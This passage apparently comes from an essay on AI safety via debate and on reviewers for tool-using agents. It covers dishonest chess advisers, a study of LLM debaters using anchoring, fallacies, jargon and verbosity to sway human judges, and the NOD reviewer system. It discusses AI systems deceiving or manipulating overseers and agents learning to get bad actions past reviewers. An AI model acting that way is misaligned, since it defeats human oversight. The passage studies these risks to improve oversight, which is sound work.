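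Zane organized only one more game, and the player, Max, lost it. Max was new to chess, the advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com, and the computer had an official rating of 1400 that Zane considered inflated. Late in the game, a dishonest adviser told Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and Max immediately captured the rook. The computer then took Max's queen.

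Zane blamed the loss mainly on the lack of time, but also said the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with such an inexperienced player. They had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as well. Max had also misread some chess notation and hadn't realized that there were two liars. Commenters disagreed about whether this spoiled the test. One argued that people supervising AI will be rushed and confused too, so a good test should include both problems. That is fair, but someone who misreads the notation could lose even with three honest advisers.

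One win and one loss, with different players and opponents, are very weak evidence of how often dishonest advisers succeed. Neither player played without advisers for comparison. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), an earlier proposal for a similar game between AI systems, has the player pick a move before hearing any advice, then either keep it or switch to a recommended one. An engine could score the choices made before and after the advice, so each game would provide dozens of measurements instead of one result.

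Dishonest advice can also mislead models. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four AI agents discuss and vote on each chess move. A single dishonest member turned a typical final advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of one to three.

### What if the advisers can play the position out?

One commenter objected that with enough time, chess advisers can basically play out the rest of the game. The judge then watches a demonstration instead of weighing an argument, as in the Go example of Irving and colleagues. The player can also learn which advisers to trust from how their earlier advice turned out. Neither is possible with the library upgrade. The commenter suggested testing a single move that strong players agree on but weak players find unclear.

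*AI debate*, a blog post from November 2023, comes close to that suggestion. Its author wrote both sides of a debate about each of two chess positions and asked readers to choose a move. In the first position, three of the five readers who posted a preference favored the weaker move, including a strong player rated 2100. One of the other two suspected the right answer mainly because it looked like a move a computer would find. The author later said that the two moves were close in strength, which makes this a poor test.

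The debaters tried to play this position out, but the readers couldn't follow them. One reader, rated about 1450, at first favoured the better move but lost trust in its advocate, whose line of play was too long to check. This reader couldn't rule out hidden traps in lines longer than about three moves. Playing a position out therefore helps only if the judge can tell whether each side is playing well. The honest side must also choose between a short argument that may leave out the proof and a long one that may look like a trick.

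In the second position, one move gave White an advantage of about two pawns and the other a disadvantage of the same size. A reader questioned both advocates at length, became 75% confident in the dishonest one and chose the blunder. The reader never asked about the capture that refuted it, and the honest advocate had no chance to mention it because the advocates could answer the reader but not each other. This is a single case, but it shows why a critic should be free to choose which point to attack. A reviewer who has to think of every question about the library upgrade may never ask about the reporting service.

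### Rhetoric and human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested particular tactics on 369 people. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and each gave three speeches. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. Each participant judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

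There were 68 debates, and in 64 of them one side used one of four tactics:

- **Anchoring:** building later arguments around the facts it had presented at the start.
- **Fallacies:** using flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization.
- **Jargon:** using legal or technical language that adds nothing to the argument.
- **Verbosity:** using more words and detail than the argument needs.

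| Who used a tactic | Number of judges | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that a tactic shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimate is half the difference between the last two rows. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but each tactic had only about 75 judges, too few to establish that any one works. The first speaker did no better with a tactic than without one, but the first row has too few judges for a reliable comparison.

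The researchers had also screened the debates, keeping a manipulated one only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation. But training on verdicts would also select the attempts that work, so the screening is fairly realistic in that setting.

The judges' accuracy is a bigger concern. They named the culprit about 52% of the time overall and 51% when neither side used a tactic, barely better than chance. This doesn't show that debate was useless, because nobody judged the cases without one, and the researchers had deliberately picked the innocent suspect whom readers of each story most often believed guilty. Other experiments have been more favourable. Michael et al. and Khan et al. found that debate helped people who lacked information the debaters had, and Carro et al. found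 that people corrected their judgments after reading debates.

Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for speaking first. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where that debater spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where that debater spoke second. But each story was run in only one order, so the last two may just have been harder. To find out, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

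### Could people learn to resist?

Participants were poor at noticing the tactics. They reported biased reasoning in 55% of the manipulated debates and in 49% of the others. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side using the tactics. These judges sided with the manipulator less often than the rest did (48% compared with 63%), but their verdicts were no more accurate. Recognizing a tactic seems to have made them distrust the speaker even when the speaker was right. Warning judges about rhetoric might therefore not improve their accuracy.

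Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, a remedy taken from courtrooms and debating contests. They did not test this, but they found that judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The difference depended heavily on the story. Judges who cited physical evidence were right much more often than the others in a story about a stolen necklace (85% compared with 25%), but somewhat less often in one about a missing quarterback (63% compared with 76%). A checklist is still sensible to try, but these figures don't show that it would work.

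Even a small bias matters when someone judges many short debates. If a person rules on 1,000 of the coding agent's actions, and a long-winded defence of each raises its chance of acceptance by 8.6 percentage points, the person will accept about 86 more actions, whether or not they are good. The person would probably not notice the bias in any single verdict, but training on the rewards from all the verdicts would reinforce long-winded defences.

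With a reward of 1 for acceptance, the style would add an average of 0.086 to the reward per action, which is small compared with the gap of 0.6 between good and bad actions in the earlier example of error rates. But if the judge can't tell two upgrades apart on their merits, the choice between them could depend on the style of the defence. The critic might learn the same tactics and cancel the effect. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, since at most one side used a tactic in each debate. The word limits mentioned earlier would help against verbosity, but not against the other three tactics.

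### Reviewing the actions of customer-service agents

*No Action Without a NOD* tests agents that use tools on the τ²-Bench benchmark. A simulated customer might want to exchange a camera or change a flight, and the agent has to help without breaking company policy. The researchers' system, NOD, has three parts. One model keeps a written record of what the customer wants and what remains to be done. Another talks to the customer and proposes actions. A reviewer checks proposed actions that would change an order, a booking or stored customer details, and can approve them, send them back for revision or block them.

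These are the results for shop customers when Qwen3-30B was the agent:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Consequential actions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.3% | 85.5% |
| "Debate": three candidate actions and a vote | 46.7% | 85.3% |
| Solver and critic | 45.3% | 83.5% |
| Written record, no reviewer | 58.2% | 82.4% |
| Written record, Qwen3-30B as reviewer | 58.2% | 82.4% |
| Written record, GPT-5.1 as reviewer (NOD) | 64.3% | 91.4% |

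The independent reviewer's lead of almost 18 points is over the vote described earlier, which is called "debate" but involves no exchange of arguments. NOD also had the advantages of the written record and a reviewer much stronger than the agent.

The written record alone accounts for 13 of the 19 points that NOD gained over the single agent. When Qwen3-30B reviewed work by the same model, neither measure changed, so the weak reviewer's lead over the "debate" came from the record, not the review. Only GPT-5.1 made a difference as a reviewer. The pattern was similar across four Qwen models, which on average completed 50.0% of the shop tasks without a reviewer, 48.8% with a reviewer of their own strength and 53.4% with GPT-5.1. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling good proposals from bad ones. One exception was the smallest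 model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 28.0% to 35.3% on the airline tasks when it reviewed itself.

The solver and critic come closest to a real exchange. The solver proposes an action, and the critic either approves it or rejects it and suggests a correction. But the solver had instructions to respond to a rejection by proposing something new, so nobody defended a good action that the critic wrongly rejected. Averaged over all six models, this set-up completed slightly fewer shop tasks than a single agent (38.8% compared with 40.7%) and slightly more airline tasks (37.7% compared with 34.2%).

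With Qwen3-14B as the agent in the shop tasks, changing the reviewer's instructions from the most lenient to the strictest raised the share of correct consequential actions from 83.4% to 87.7% but lowered task completion from 50.9% to 45.3%. Which instructions are better depends on how much damage a wrong action does. NOD reviews only consequential actions, and with Qwen3-30B in the shop tasks, the reviewer stepped in on about 27% of the agent's turns.

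These experiments used verdicts to control what the agent did, not to train it, so they can't show whether an agent would learn to get bad actions past its reviewer.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published study in which one model argues for a single tool call, another argues against it and a judge decides. Several systems include some of these parts. *ToolSafe* (2026) uses a single model to check each tool call before the agent carries it out. In Lin and colleagues' system, a critic and a defender argue about a chatbot's reply. In *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026), a defender answers an evaluator's criticism of a task that the agent has already finished. *MADRA* (2025) has models debate whether a household robot should refuse an entire task.

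*ORBITER* (2026), a system for planning deliveries, compares possible next stops, so it does concern single actions. It gathers evidence about the rival stops and proposes one, and an independent critic then approves it, rejects it or asks for another observation. No advocates argue for the rival stops, but the option to ask for another observation would be useful in a debate. A critic of the library upgrade could use it to demand the trial run of old reports suggested earlier, if the agent hadn't done one.

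*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) suggests that a proponent could add information about where the values in a tool call came from. It tested models that judge whether an agent has filled in a tool call correctly. In one example, the agent used a correct vehicle ID from an earlier tool call. The judges couldn't see where the ID came from, and all four rejected it. Larger judges had the same problem. When the source of the correct value was hidden and a wrong value was visible, no judge did better than chance at telling them apart. Showing the judge the full history reduced the problem for values that came from earlier steps.

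A proponent could point the judge to the right line of that history, which may be thousands of lines long. This would be a better reason to let the acting agent speak than any in the experiments on code and puzzles, where the judge could already read everything relevant. The judge would still have to look up the line, because a dishonest proponent could cite a source that doesn't exist.
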